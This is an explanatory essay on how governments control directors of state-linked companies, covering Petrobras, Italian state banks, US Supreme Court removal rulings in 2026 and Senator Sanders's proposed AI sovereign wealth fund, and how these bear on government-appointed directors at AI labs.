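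Petrobras's chief executive must also be a director. In practice, Brazil's president chooses the chief executive, and the Ministry of Mines and Energy sends the company the name by letter. The government's six directors can then outvote the other five. If any of the six refused to support the choice, the government could call a shareholders' meeting and replace them, because Brazilian company law lets shareholders remove directors at any time without giving a reason.

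### What Law 13.303 requires

From 2014, the Operation Car Wash investigation found that construction companies had overcharged Petrobras and shared the money with its executives and politicians. Political parties had secured some of those executives their jobs. According to the Senado Federal, investors and industry groups told senators at a 2015 hearing that state companies needed independent directors. The law that followed was meant to shield appointments from party interference, which the legal scholar Lupion calls "unfortunately common" in *Estatuto Jurídico das Estatais* (2019).

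The table summarizes the main rules in the Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei nº 13.303, de 30 de junho de 2016* (2016).

| Subject | Rule | What the government can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Ten years in the company's field or a related one, or four years in a senior post, relevant research or teaching, or professional practice | Count years in a senior government post |
| Public office | No ministers, legislators, regulators' representatives or senior political appointees, and none of their close relatives | Name a senior official who also has a permanent civil service job |
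| Party work | No party officers, and a 36-month wait after helping to run a party or an election campaign | Name ordinary party members |
| Independence | At least 25% of directors must be independent | Count directors elected by minority shareholders |
| Vetting | A company committee checks nominees and publishes its minutes | Elect a nominee the committee rejected |
| Term | Two years at most, with up to three renewals in a row | Dismiss a director early |

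The law requires at least a quarter of the board's 11 seats, rounded up to three, to go to independent directors. Other investors elected four directors in 2026, so the government could have met the quota without naming any independent directors itself.

The law's definition of "independent" also leaves room for interpretation. It excludes anyone who, in the past three years, has had a tie to the controlling shareholder that could compromise their independence. In early 2024 Rafael Dubeux was the deputy executive secretary of the Finance Ministry, according to The Brazilian Report. In April 2025 the shareholders' meeting declared him an independent director, Petrobras (2025) announced. The shareholders, with the government holding most of the votes, evidently decided that his senior government job was not a disqualifying tie.

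### Four ousted chief executives

President Jair Bolsonaro wanted cheaper fuel, but Petrobras set its prices by the world market. On February 19, 2021, he named Joaquim Silva e Luna, a retired general, to replace the chief executive, Roberto Castello Branco. Argus Media reported that four other executives then decided to leave when their contracts ended.

Silva e Luna turned out to follow market prices too, and Bolsonaro's government replaced him after a steep price rise in March 2022. The next chief executive, José Mauro Coelho, raised prices again and lasted about two months. By the end of June, Petrobras had its fourth chief executive under Bolsonaro.

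Other parts of the 2016 law may help explain why these men resisted. The government must use its control in the company's interest, and shareholders can sue it for abusing that power. If Petrobras takes on a duty that a private competitor would not have, a law or regulation must define the duty, a public contract must set it out, and the company must publish the cost. A chief executive who sold fuel at a loss only because the president asked him to would have lacked this legal basis. Bolsonaro could not easily order a chief executive to do so, so he replaced him instead.

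Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who took office in January 2023, chose Jean Paul Prates, a senator from his own Workers' Party, to run Petrobras. In May 2023 the company stopped tying its prices to the cost of imports, as Lula had promised voters. Prates later lost his job over dividends. In March 2024 Petrobras withheld an extra payment to shareholders after its second-highest annual profit, and its share price fell sharply. Prates defended the decision, saying it was "legitimate" for the board to be "guided by the President", according to eNCA's *Chief of state oil company dismissed in Brazil*. The board approved the dividend in late April.

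Lula fired Prates in mid-May, according to people familiar with the decision cited in Bloomberg's *Brazil President Lula fires Petrobras CEO after dividend dispute*. In its letter, the ministry mentioned Prates's own request to negotiate an early exit and nominated Magda Chambriard, a former energy regulator, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Petrobras removes CEO, CFO* (2024). The company's announcements alone would have suggested a resignation rather than a dismissal by the president. FX Leaders (2024) reported that Prates was the fourth chief executive in four years to lose the job for political reasons and that the preferred shares fell 6%.

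### Rejected nominees and the Supreme Court

The government has also elected directors whom the company judged unfit. In April 2023 Lula's nominees included Sérgio Rezende, who sat on the national board of the Brazilian Socialist Party, and Efrain Cruz, the second-ranking official at the energy ministry. The Brazilian Report (2023) found that both failed the test in Petrobras's bylaws and that the shareholders' meeting elected them anyway. In August 2022 Bolsonaro's government had also elected two officials whom the company's board had rejected over conflicts of interest. The vetting committee can embarrass the government by publishing its objections, but its legal role is only to assist the controlling shareholder.

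By then the Supreme Court had weakened the law itself. A court agenda from the national transport confederation (CNT, 2023) records that the Communist Party of Brazil, an ally of Lula, had challenged the bar on ministers and senior appointees and the 36-month wait. In March 2023 Justice Ricardo Lewandowski suspended both by injunction. People who had left their party posts no longer had to wait, although nominees still needed a clean reputation and relevant experience. A person interviewed by Brasil de Fato said the injunction made appointments early in Lula's term possible.

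The full court resumed the case on May 8, 2024, according to the law firm BMA (2024), and upheld the law that month. But it let everyone the government had appointed under the injunction keep their posts. The injunction had suspended the restrictions for about 14 months near the start of a presidential term, when a new government has the most jobs to fill.

A lower court was also slow to act. In 2024 a federal court in São Paulo temporarily removed Rezende at the request of a state lawmaker from the libertarian Novo party, but he had already served almost a year and was due to leave at the end of April.

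The lawsuit is nonetheless fairly good evidence that the waiting period had worked, because a party would be unlikely to challenge a rule in the Supreme Court unless it had blocked someone the party wanted to appoint.

### The cooking gas auction of 2026

Fuel prices became a political problem again in 2026, when war in Iran pushed them up while Lula was running for reelection. In March Petrobras auctioned liquefied petroleum gas, which many Brazilians cook with, and buyers paid about double the local reference price. On April 2 Lula said on television that the auction had gone against the wishes of the company's management and that "we are going to annul" it, according to *Lula wanted to cancel Petrobras' liquefied gas auction* (2026).

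Within days the board dismissed Claudio Schlosser, the executive in charge of sales, with immediate effect. ChemXplore's *Petrobras names Angélica Laureano to executive board* (2026) gives his replacement's start date as April 7. The timing suggests that he was dismissed because of the auction but does not prove it. Petrobras agreed to pay the winning bidders the difference between their bids and import prices rather than cancel the sale outright, at a cost it did not specify, according to AllMind AI's *Brazil's Petrobras to reimburse winners of LPG auction criticized by Lula*.

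On April 16 the shareholders elected Guilherme Mello as chairman. He had been the Finance Ministry's secretary of economic policy and was moving to a senior post at the Planning Ministry, according to The Rio Times' *Petrobras Board* (2026). His professorship at a public university may count as the permanent public job that the restored law requires of senior appointees. Three investment firms had nominated a former director, Mauro da Cunha, as an independent voice on the board, according to PRI's *Allocate Cumulative Votes to Mauro Gentile Rodrigues da Cunha*, but he did not win a seat.

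Lula denied in June that his government interfered in Petrobras, but insisted on his right to discuss its role (Jornal de Brasília's *Governo não tem ingerência na Petrobras* (2026)). In August, Jornal de Brasília's *Lula troca conselheiros de estatais e dá cargos a aliados* (2026) reported that he had replaced directors at state companies and given seats to allies. The seats paid up to R$31,000 a month on top of an official's salary, which could take the total above the public service pay cap of R$46,300. An official with such a seat would lose substantial income by defying the president.

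### Party-appointed chairs at Italian banks

The Petrobras record shows presidents replacing people, but it can't be used to measure how much political appointees change a company's everyday decisions. The best-known measurement comes from Italy, where political parties shared out the top jobs at state-owned banks. A single committee filled 131 of these jobs in three meetings at the end of 1992.

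Sapienza (2004), in *The effects of government ownership on bank lending*, used confidential records of loans from 85 banks between 1991 and 1995. She compared the interest rates that state-owned and private banks charged the same company, or two very similar companies, for the same kind of credit. The state-owned banks' rates were about 0.44 percentage points lower.

That gap might reflect a wish to help poor regions, so Sapienza looked at politics directly. She used newspapers to identify the party of the chair at 36 state-owned banks and matched 26,698 yearly records of a company's borrowing with election results in the borrower's province. Loans were cheaper where the chair's party was stronger. A rise of one standard deviation in the party's vote share went with interest rates 2 basis points lower, or 3.5 at banks run from the national level.

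The largest party's share of the vote ran from 7% in Bolzano to 52% in Avellino, which meant that a borrower in Avellino paid 9 basis points less in interest than one in Bolzano. When Sapienza compared loans by the same national bank in both provinces, the difference was 12.5 basis points, or €1,250 a year on a loan of €1 million.

The finding is fairly convincing because the comparison is within one bank, so differences in price between banks cannot explain it. But the effect is small, and Sapienza could not see whether the borrowers supported the party. The chairs of Italian banks often acted as chief executives, so they had much more control over lending than one of seven directors would have over an AI model.

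There seems to be no comparable statistical study of Brazil's 2016 law. Companies with annual revenue below R$90 million are exempt from most of the appointment rules if their government has written its own, so a researcher could compare the directors and decisions of companies just above and just below that threshold.

### Whether an elected government should direct its own company

Lula's defenders can fairly ask why he should not direct Petrobras. Voters elected him after he promised cheaper fuel, the state controls the company, and private investors knew this when they bought their shares. Lula has often accused Petrobras executives of thinking only of shareholders and forgetting consumers. If no minister could influence the company, it might serve only its private investors.

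The 2016 law is largely consistent with this argument. It gives state companies a public purpose and requires them to set out their policy goals, and the cost of those goals, in an annual public letter. Lula could have proposed a cooking gas subsidy with a published cost. Instead, he criticized the auction on television, and Petrobras, which is mostly owned by private investors, paid an undisclosed sum. The main problem, as with Edward Heath and BP, was that the leader preferred not to put what he wanted in a formal order.

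The argument from elections is weaker for an AI lab. Brazilians know what they pay for gas and can vote accordingly, but they could not easily tell whether a president's director had made a chatbot favor the ruling party. The chatbot might also influence the election in which they would judge the president.

### Qualified people whom a president can replace

Brazil's rules would have changed some appointments at other companies. The ban on regulators' representatives would have kept Wu Shugang, who came from China's internet regulator, off the board of ByteDance's Chinese unit. Requiring ten years' experience might also produce directors who understand a lab's safety tests, whereas BP's government directors lacked comparable expertise in oil. But the law also bars anyone who has a conflict of interest or has recently done business with the company, and many experts in frontier AI have ties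 to the labs.

None of these rules protects a director after the appointment. Suppose one qualified candidate in four would do what a president wanted, and the president could not tell in advance which ones. A president who could not replace the first choice would have a 25% chance of getting a compliant director, while one who could dismiss each disappointing choice and try again would have a 68% chance within four attempts (1 − 0.75⁴). Later candidates would also know why their predecessors had left, which would probably make them more compliant than the first.

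## US court rulings on when a president may remove appointees

Brazilian company law let presidents repeatedly replace people at Petrobras. In the United States, the Constitution also affects whom a president may dismiss. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court allowed the president to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. That ruling probably applies to most independent agencies, but in a second case decided the same day, the Court kept legal protection against removal for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Neither case involved a company director, so the rulings' effect on a government-appointed director at an AI lab is uncertain.

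### Why the power to dismiss matters

Appointees whom the president can remove at will have reason to obey before they receive any order. They can usually guess what the president wants, and they know they may lose their jobs if they vote the other way. For-cause removal, which allows dismissal only on grounds listed in law, weakens this pressure because an unwelcome vote is not one of those grounds.

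A fixed term alone does not protect an appointee from removal. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court's Federal Reserve case, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a term without protection from removal is only "a ceiling on his time in office, not a floor". The grounds for removal must also be demanding. If any past mistake were enough, a president could search an official's history for a pretext. The official would know this, and Roberts wrote that it "would surely weigh on him as he decided what to say".

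Supporters of presidential control accept that the power to dismiss officials makes them dependent on the president, and consider that the purpose of the power. In 1789 James Madison wanted a "chain of dependence" from the lowest officers up to the president, and from the president to the public. The dispute is about which officials belong in that chain.

### The rule of *Humphrey's Executor*

In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that President Woodrow Wilson could fire a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, even though an 1876 law required it. The court limited that power nine years later in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

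President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a member of the FTC, which polices unfair business practices. Humphrey was two years into a seven-year term. Congress had allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt cited none of these. Humphrey died soon afterward, and the executor of his estate sued for the unpaid salary.

The court ruled unanimously for the estate, reasoning that the FTC exercised no part of the president's executive power. In the court's view, the commission was helping Congress when it investigated an industry and the courts when it recommended remedies in antitrust cases. Congress could therefore protect the commissioners from removal by the president. Congress later created many more agencies with similar protection.

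### How the court overruled it

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which considered themselves bound by the 1935 ruling in *Humphrey's Executor*. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices sided with Trump and overruled that precedent.

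Roberts, who wrote for the majority, started from the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to one president. He reasoned that nobody can carry out all the country's laws alone, so the president needs officers, who use the president's power and not their own. If the president could not remove them, he would be responsible for decisions he could not control. Roberts found support in the First Congress, whose 1789 laws creating the first departments were worded on the assumption that the president already had the power of removal.

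The majority then looked at the FTC's current work, which includes enforcing about 80 statutes, writing binding rules, judging some cases itself and suing companies for penalties that can run into billions of dollars. Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it", when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties.

He also argued that protected agencies had never been free of politics. Officials who do not fear the president tend to listen more to the members of Congress who control their budgets and powers. He thought voters should at least know who is responsible for an agency's decisions.

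Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), she pointed out that the Constitution has no clause on removing such officials and that its drafters did not debate one. She read the events of 1789 more narrowly, arguing that the House decided the president had some power of removal, not that Congress could never limit it. Congress had also been creating independent agencies since 1887, and presidents of both parties had signed the laws.

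The historical record seems less clear than Roberts suggested, since the 1789 debate had at least three sides and Congress never voted on a for-cause rule. But his reasoning is now the law, and dozens of agencies have removal clauses much like the FTC's.

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about the result. Congress may have given these agencies power to write rules and judge disputes only because it thought presidents could not control them. Gorsuch asked whether a business "out of favor with the party in control of the White House" could survive if several agencies acted against it together. An AI lab that refused a president's request might now face an FTC investigation as well as the export controls and blacklists that the executive used in 2026.

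Gorsuch also gave a reason not to idealize the old system. Humphrey seems to have got his post mainly through loyalty to the Republican Party, and he had close ties to lumber companies that had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation. Rules that allow removal only for cause protect partisan appointees as much as expert ones.

### What the court left open

The majority did not define the limits of executive power. Roberts noted that Congress has also granted charters to the Boy Scouts of America, Georgetown University and a society of florists, whose leaders do not answer to the president. Justice Clarence Thomas joined all of the majority opinion except the part containing this passage.

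The court also postponed a decision on specialist courts such as the Tax Court. It did not address "inferior officers", who work under a department head, or say whether the FTC's earlier decisions remain valid. The law firm Paul, Weiss expects companies to challenge some of those decisions by arguing that Congress would not have given such broad powers to a commission that was not independent.

### The exception for the Federal Reserve

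Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, in August 2025. No president had fired a governor in the central bank's 111-year history. Cook's term ran until 2038, and the law allowed the president to remove her only "for cause". On August 20 a housing official, William Pulte, published a letter accusing her of committing mortgage fraud before she took office. Less than half an hour later, Trump posted that she "must resign, now!!!", and he sent her a dismissal letter on August 25.

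The court voted five to four to let Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continued. The law entitled her to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, and the majority held that a social media post did not meet those requirements. The justices did not decide whether the mortgage allegations were true or would justify removing her. Trump could try again to remove her after giving her a chance to respond and considering her response.

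The government argued that only the president could judge what counted as cause. Roberts replied that this would turn Cook's protection into "little more than at-will employment". Courts must ask how serious the alleged misconduct is, how closely it relates to the governor's duties, and whether the president simply wants a more agreeable replacement.

An order keeping an official in office during a lawsuit can matter as much as the final ruling, because the official would otherwise miss months of votes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Supreme Court kept a member of the National Labor Relations Board out of her post while she sued, but let Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, stay in hers.

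Congress may protect a Federal Reserve governor from removal, but not an FTC commissioner. The majority based this distinction on the First and Second Banks of the United States, which the founding generation and its successors had kept free of presidential control. Roberts drew from them the principle that politicians should not interfere with monetary policy (the management of money and interest rates).

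The history supports this only partly. Jackson could dismiss the directors he appointed to the Second Bank at will, but the bank was independent because private shareholders elected most of its directors. By contrast, the president appoints all seven Federal Reserve governors. Thomas added in dissent that the early banks had no power to regulate anyone. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who also dissented, saw a "serious tension" with the FTC ruling.

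A partly public AI company might resemble the Second Bank more than the Federal Reserve does, since it would have private and public owners, sell a service and regulate nobody. But the comparison would support a board with a private majority, not protecting the government's directors from removal. The exception is also narrow. The majority declined to suggest that Congress could give the Federal Reserve regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy, so lawmakers could not count on protecting an AI regulator by placing it there.

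### The dismissals at the Election Assistance Commission

Ten days after the rulings, and about four months before the midterm elections, Trump removed the last members of the Election Assistance Commission, which helps state and local officials run elections. *Trump Fires Election Assistance Commission Members Ahead of Midterms* (Erickson and Banco, 2026) reported that the White House dismissed the two Democrats by email and that the one remaining Republican resigned. ProPublica named the Democrats as Benjamin Hovland and Thomas Hicks, and reported that the White House had allowed the Republican, Christy McCormick, to resign. Trump had appointed Hovland during his first term, according to PBS's *Trump ousts election commission members in latest push to reshape U.S. voting*.

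A White House official cited the FTC ruling as authority for Trump to remove people who "may not be totally aligned" with the task of securing elections, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump empties out election commission leadership just months before midterms* (2026). In that explanation, the official did not accuse either commissioner of neglect or misconduct.

Trump may not have needed the FTC ruling to dismiss the commissioners. The 2002 law that created the commission sets four-year terms but lists no grounds for dismissal, so under the reasoning in Cook's case the terms only limited how long commissioners could serve. Custom seems to have been their main protection. Gorsuch made a similar point about the agency that regulates financial markets, whose members have no written protection but whom presidents had generally treated as protected. The FTC ruling appears to have weakened this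 custom as well as the legal protections against removal.

According to FedManager's *President Trump Ousts Election Assistance Commission Members as Democrats Blast Move*, the dismissals left the commission unable to take official action until the Senate confirms new members. No more than two of its four members may come from one party, which limits whom Trump can appoint but did not stop him from emptying the commission. If a president dismissed the public director of an AI lab, the other directors could normally carry on, unless the lab's quorum rules required the public director to be present.

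### Whether a company director is a federal officer

The Supreme Court generally treats people as officers of the United States if they hold a continuing post under federal law and exercise significant authority under it. If a government-appointed director at an AI lab counted as an officer, Congress could not appoint the director itself, under the court's ruling in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). The director's status would also help decide whether courts could enforce the removal clause in Senator Bernie Sanders's 2026 bill for public ownership of AI labs.

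The main argument against officer status is that a director of OpenAI or Anthropic gets their power from Delaware corporate law and the company's charter. The director votes on what the company does with its own money and models, but cannot fine a competitor, write rules for other companies or sue anyone in the government's name. That role is very different from carrying out a mandate from Congress against private parties. As Thomas noted, Alexander Hamilton defended the First Bank in similar terms, arguing that its powers would "only concern the disposition of its own property".

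A director's fiduciary duty to the company supports the same conclusion, because Roberts described executive officers as people who help the president carry out the president's duties.

If the director is not an officer of the United States, the Constitution neither requires nor forbids removal at will, so Congress or the company can set the rule. Delaware law normally lets shareholders remove a director without cause, but if directors serve staggered terms, shareholders need cause unless the charter provides otherwise. A Delaware lab could therefore use staggered terms to give a government-appointed director some protection from removal without new legislation.

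A president might counter that the director holds a post created by federal law and looks after public property in the form of the government's shares. The president could also cite *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010). Congress had set up the board as a private nonprofit and provided that its members were not federal officers, but the court treated them as officers and struck down part of their protection from removal.

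That board, though, regulates accounting firms and can punish them, so the case only weakly supports treating a director as an officer when the director's only power is one vote on a company's own business. The support would be much stronger if Congress also told the director to enforce federal safety rules inside the lab.

| Role at the lab | Does it involve executive power? | Could Congress prevent dismissal at will? |
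|---|---|---|
| Voting on the lab's own budget and products | Probably not | Probably |
| Casting the same vote while employed by the Commerce Department | Probably not as a director | Perhaps, but the president could still threaten the government job |
| Enforcing federal safety rules inside the lab | Probably | Probably not |
| Vetoing releases under a national security agreement | Almost certainly | Almost certainly not |

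Congress could therefore probably protect a public director who had only an ordinary vote from removal by the president, but a director who could stop a dangerous release on the government's behalf would be the hardest to protect. At U.S. Steel, David Shapiro's board seat belongs in the second row of the table, and William Kimmitt's power to refuse consent is close to the last row.

### The Corporation for Public Broadcasting

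The closest test of these arguments involved the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, a nonprofit that passed federal money to public radio and television stations. Congress wrote in the Public Broadcasting Act of 1967 that the corporation "will not be an agency or establishment of the United States Government" and that directors do not become federal officers by serving on the board. But the president appoints all the directors, with the Senate's consent, for six-year terms, and the act lists no grounds for removing them.

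On April 28, 2025, the White House emailed three of the five sitting directors, Diane Kaplan, Laura Ross and Thomas Rothman, to say they were dismissed. They and the corporation sued the next day, arguing that Congress had deliberately kept the corporation out of the president's control. The government relied on an old legal presumption that the power to appoint someone includes the power to remove them.

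The board then amended its bylaws so that nobody, "including the President of the United States", could remove a director unless two-thirds of the other directors agreed. It relied on District of Columbia law, which lets a nonprofit's bylaws restrict removal by whoever appointed a director.

Judge Randolph Moss refused on June 8 to issue a temporary order protecting the three directors. He found that they had not shown that they would probably win or that they faced irreparable harm. But he did not order them to leave, and they continued to serve. In July the Justice Department sued to remove them and recover their pay.

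That same month, Congress cancelled two years of funding that it had already approved for the corporation, about $1.1 billion, which in practice ended the dispute. The corporation announced in August that it would wind down, and its board voted in January 2026 to dissolve it. It seems to have closed without an appeals court deciding whether the president could dismiss its directors.

The corporation gave grants and did not regulate stations, which suggests that its directors would not have counted as executive officers under the 2026 ruling. Yet distributing money as Congress directs is arguably a way of carrying out the law. An AI lab's director would have a better claim to be outside the executive branch, because private founders created the lab and it earns its own revenue.

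The bylaw at least delayed the president, and an AI lab could adopt a similar one before accepting a government-appointed director, though the government might refuse to invest on those terms. A lab would also be less vulnerable than the broadcasting corporation to Congress cutting its funding, but officials can target a lab's contracts instead, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

### When a corporation counts as part of the government

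A corporation may have to respect constitutional rights as the government does, even if its directors are not executive officers. The Supreme Court's 1995 *Lebron* ruling on Amtrak, the passenger railroad, arose from a dispute over an illuminated billboard in New York's Penn Station. The artist Michael Lebron had arranged to use it for a work attacking the Coors brewing family's support for conservative causes. Amtrak refused to show the work because it did not accept political advertising there.

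Amtrak argued that it was a private company and so could not violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech from the government. Congress had declared that Amtrak, like the broadcasting corporation, was not a government agency. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for eight of the nine justices, concluded that this label could exempt Amtrak from ordinary statutes but not from the Constitution. Otherwise, he reasoned, the government could escape its duty to respect rights simply by acting through a corporation.

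Under Scalia's test, a corporation counts as governmental if the government created it by special law, it exists to pursue governmental objectives, and the government permanently controls most appointments to its board. The broadcasting corporation met all three conditions. In 2015 the court also treated Amtrak as governmental in a dispute over Amtrak's role in setting standards for other railroads, so the principle applies beyond free speech cases.

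OpenAI and Anthropic do not clearly meet any of the conditions. Their founders set them up under Delaware's general corporate law, and both companies chose their own public missions. If the government held one board seat and a golden share in either company, it could veto decisions but could not appoint most of the board, so the company would still not meet the condition on appointments.

*Lebron* might not apply even if the government bought most of a lab's shares, because Scalia distinguished Amtrak from a private company whose stock the government temporarily owns. Congress could meet *Lebron*'s conditions more reliably by giving a lab a new charter under a special law and permanently reserving most board seats for the government.

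### Free speech at a government-controlled lab

A lab that counted as part of the government could not punish users for their political views. If it closed a newspaper's account because the newspaper had criticized the president, the newspaper could sue the lab under the First Amendment. If the lab were private, the newspaper would need to prove that officials were behind the closure.

The lab could still enforce some neutral rules. Lebron won the right to sue Amtrak but lost his case because the appeals court found that Amtrak had excluded all political advertising from the display and had not singled out his opinion. A lab that barred all election campaigns from using its chatbot might win for the same reason.

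The chatbot's own answers would be harder to control. The First Amendment restricts how the government treats other people's speech, but generally leaves it free to express its own views. Courts have not decided whose speech a chatbot's answers are. If they treated the answers as the government's, a public lab might be allowed to train a model to praise the president's policies, and a user who objected would need some other law to stop it.

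A lab that was legally part of the government would probably also lose its free-speech rights against the executive. It could hardly win on the grounds that helped Anthropic in California, so its managers would have less protection if they refused a president's request to change the model.

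## The 2026 proposals for public ownership of AI labs

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed that the federal government take half the stock of every large US AI company and seats on its board. OpenAI had already suggested giving the government a small stake, and President Trump spoke warmly of a "partnership" with the labs. Only Sanders wrote rules for choosing directors. His rules place a commission between the president and the boards, but the president could probably dismiss its members.

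### How the fund would get half of each company

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, S. 4825) on June 18. It would tax companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. They would pay in stock, which a new government investment fund would hold. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business.

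The company would have to issue new stock. *An End to AI Competition?*, a paper from the American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, gives the example of a company with 100 shares. The company would have to create 100 more and give them to the Treasury. Its existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. Whenever the company later issued stock to an investor or an employee, it would owe the fund the same number of shares.

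The fund's holding could also rise above half. If the company bought back 10 of the 100 private shares, the fund would own 100 of the remaining 190, or about 53%, because the Act does not require the fund to give up shares after a buyback. A company that underpaid the tax would also owe a penalty, calculated at a rate of 60% instead of 50%.

### The commission between the president and the boards

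An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury Department, would vote the fund's shares and choose its directors. The president would nominate the seven commissioners from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader (for four seats, including the chair) and the House speaker (for the other three), and the Senate would have to confirm them.

| Position | Who chooses | Term | Grounds for removal |
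|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | The president, from a congressional leader's list, with the Senate's consent | Five years | Inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance |
| Fund's director at a company | The commission | None stated | None stated |

Sanders's office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the nominees would come from a list of "bipartisan names", but the Act does not require a leader to list anyone from the other party. For five of the seats, the leader must consult the chair of a relevant committee and its senior member from the other party, but does not have to take their advice. No more than four commissioners may belong to the same party, but an independent who always sided with the majority would not count toward that limit. Sanders is an independent who usually votes with the Democrats.

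The terms are not staggered, so one president and a friendly Congress could fill all seven seats at once. If they did so a year before a new president took office, those directors would serve through the new president's entire first term. The new president would have a strong reason to look for a way to dismiss them.

The rules on who may serve mostly concern ties to AI companies. Commissioners may not own stock in an AI company or have worked for one in the previous two years, and they may not join one for five years after they leave. The rules do not exclude party officers or recent campaign staff, who must wait three years before they can be appointed under Brazil's law on state companies. The Act seems to be written for a commission that includes serving officials, because it sets pay only for commissioners who are not already federal employees.

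### If the president can dismiss the commissioners

The Act allows the president to remove a commissioner "only for inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The same words protected members of the Federal Trade Commission until *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the Supreme Court decided eleven days after Sanders introduced his bill.

Courts would probably strike down the clause protecting the commission's members from removal. The government would have acquired its shares by taxation, and Congress would be telling a body inside the Treasury to use them for public purposes at private companies. That looks close to carrying out a mandate from Congress against private parties. The clause might survive, though, because the commission would vote shares that the government owned, much as the early national banks managed their own property, and would not write rules for companies or fine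 them. If the clause were struck down, the commission would continue with members whom the president could fire, since courts usually leave the rest of such a law in place.

A president who fired commissioners could not replace them without the Senate and the congressional leaders. The Act sets no minimum number of names for a list and no procedure for when the president rejects them all, so a hostile Congress could delay replacements for a long time.

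But the president might not need replacements. If three of the seven commissioners supported the president and the president dismissed the other four, the three might be able to vote the fund's shares by themselves, because the Act sets no quorum. If a court required four members to be present, the commission could do nothing, as happened at the Election Assistance Commission after Trump's dismissals.

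The new majority could then replace the fund's directors, though perhaps not immediately. Delaware law generally requires more than half of the voting shares to remove a director mid-term, and the commission would have exactly half. It would need support from some private shareholders or have to wait for the next election, which most companies hold every year. This would give fund directors some months of protection, which the drafters may not have intended.

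The administration would have a say even if the removal clause survived, because the commission must manage the fund "in consultation with the Secretary of Labor", whom the president can dismiss at will.

### What the fund's directors would owe the company

The commission must choose "qualified individuals" as directors, but the Act does not define the phrase. A director would not need to know anything about AI or to be independent of the White House.

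The directors would have to advance five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do so even when this conflicted with the company's financial interests. Nobody could sue them or challenge a board's decision for advancing those goals. American Action Forum points out that other directors who voted with them would have the same protection.

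A director of an ordinary company can refuse a president's harmful request on the ground that fiduciary duty forbids it. The Act would weaken that ground whenever someone could describe the request as serving one of the five goals. A president who wanted to delay a model until after an election could cite public safety. A director who complied only to help the president's party would have no protection, since that is not one of the goals, but a shareholder who sued would have to prove that the safety argument was a pretext.

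Outsiders would learn little about what the directors did. Every three months the commission would have to publish its votes as a shareholder, on matters such as elections and mergers, but not the directors' votes in board meetings. Another clause requires an annual report on the positions taken by "each commissioner serving on the board of directors" of an AI company. The Act bars commissioners from those boards, so read literally, the clause applies to no one. The drafters probably meant the fund's directors, and a small amendment would fix this. Even then, the report would omit important non-public information, which would often include a model's release date.

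### Electing directors with exactly half the votes

In a New York Times article published before the bill, Senator Bernie Sanders promised the government "an equal representation on each company's board". The quotation appears in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026), whose first author is Nathan E. Sanders, not the senator. The bill goes further, requiring the commission to elect "the largest number" of directors that the fund's shares entitle it to.

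That number could be the whole board. Under Delaware's default rules, shareholders can cast one vote per share for every open seat, and the candidates with the most votes win. The fund would always vote all its shares, but many private shareholders never vote. If private shareholders cast 80% of their votes, the fund could outvote them 50 to 40 for every seat.

If every private shareholder voted against the fund, the result would be a tie, and the existing directors would stay in office until one side won. Cumulative voting, which Petrobras uses, would let each side elect about half the board. The commission might also read "entitle" to mean only the seats it was certain to win. The bill does not settle the question, although the answer could determine whether the fund shares control of a company or has full control.

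### What would happen to the special rights at OpenAI and Anthropic

The fund would take half of each class of stock, not just half of the total. This matters at the two labs because their ordinary shareholders do not choose most of the directors.

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's entire board. California's agreement with OpenAI restricts the creation of "other" shares that can vote on directors, which suggests that the Foundation's right to appoint directors is attached to a class of stock. If so, OpenAI would have to issue an equal amount of that stock to the fund. The Act overrides any charter rule requiring approval for new shares, and a federal law would normally prevail over an agreement with a state. The Foundation and the fund would then have equal votes on every director. However, if the Foundation's right does not depend on its stock, the fund might own half of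 OpenAI but be unable to elect any directors.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors through stock that has no economic value. The Act covers all "stock", so the fund would apparently get as many of these shares as the Trust has, and the two would have to agree on anyone who fills a board seat that the Trust now elects.

The founders' single share is harder to split because it carries 50.1% of the vote on the remaining directors, and two shares cannot each carry 50.1%. If the founders and the fund divided that vote equally, the fund would have 25.05% from its special share. Half of the other shareholders' votes would add 24.95%, bringing its total to exactly 50%.

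The Foundation and the Trust would always vote, so the fund could not win their seats through low turnout, and a tie would favor the current directors. The fund would probably have to negotiate, and an equal split of the seats is an obvious compromise.

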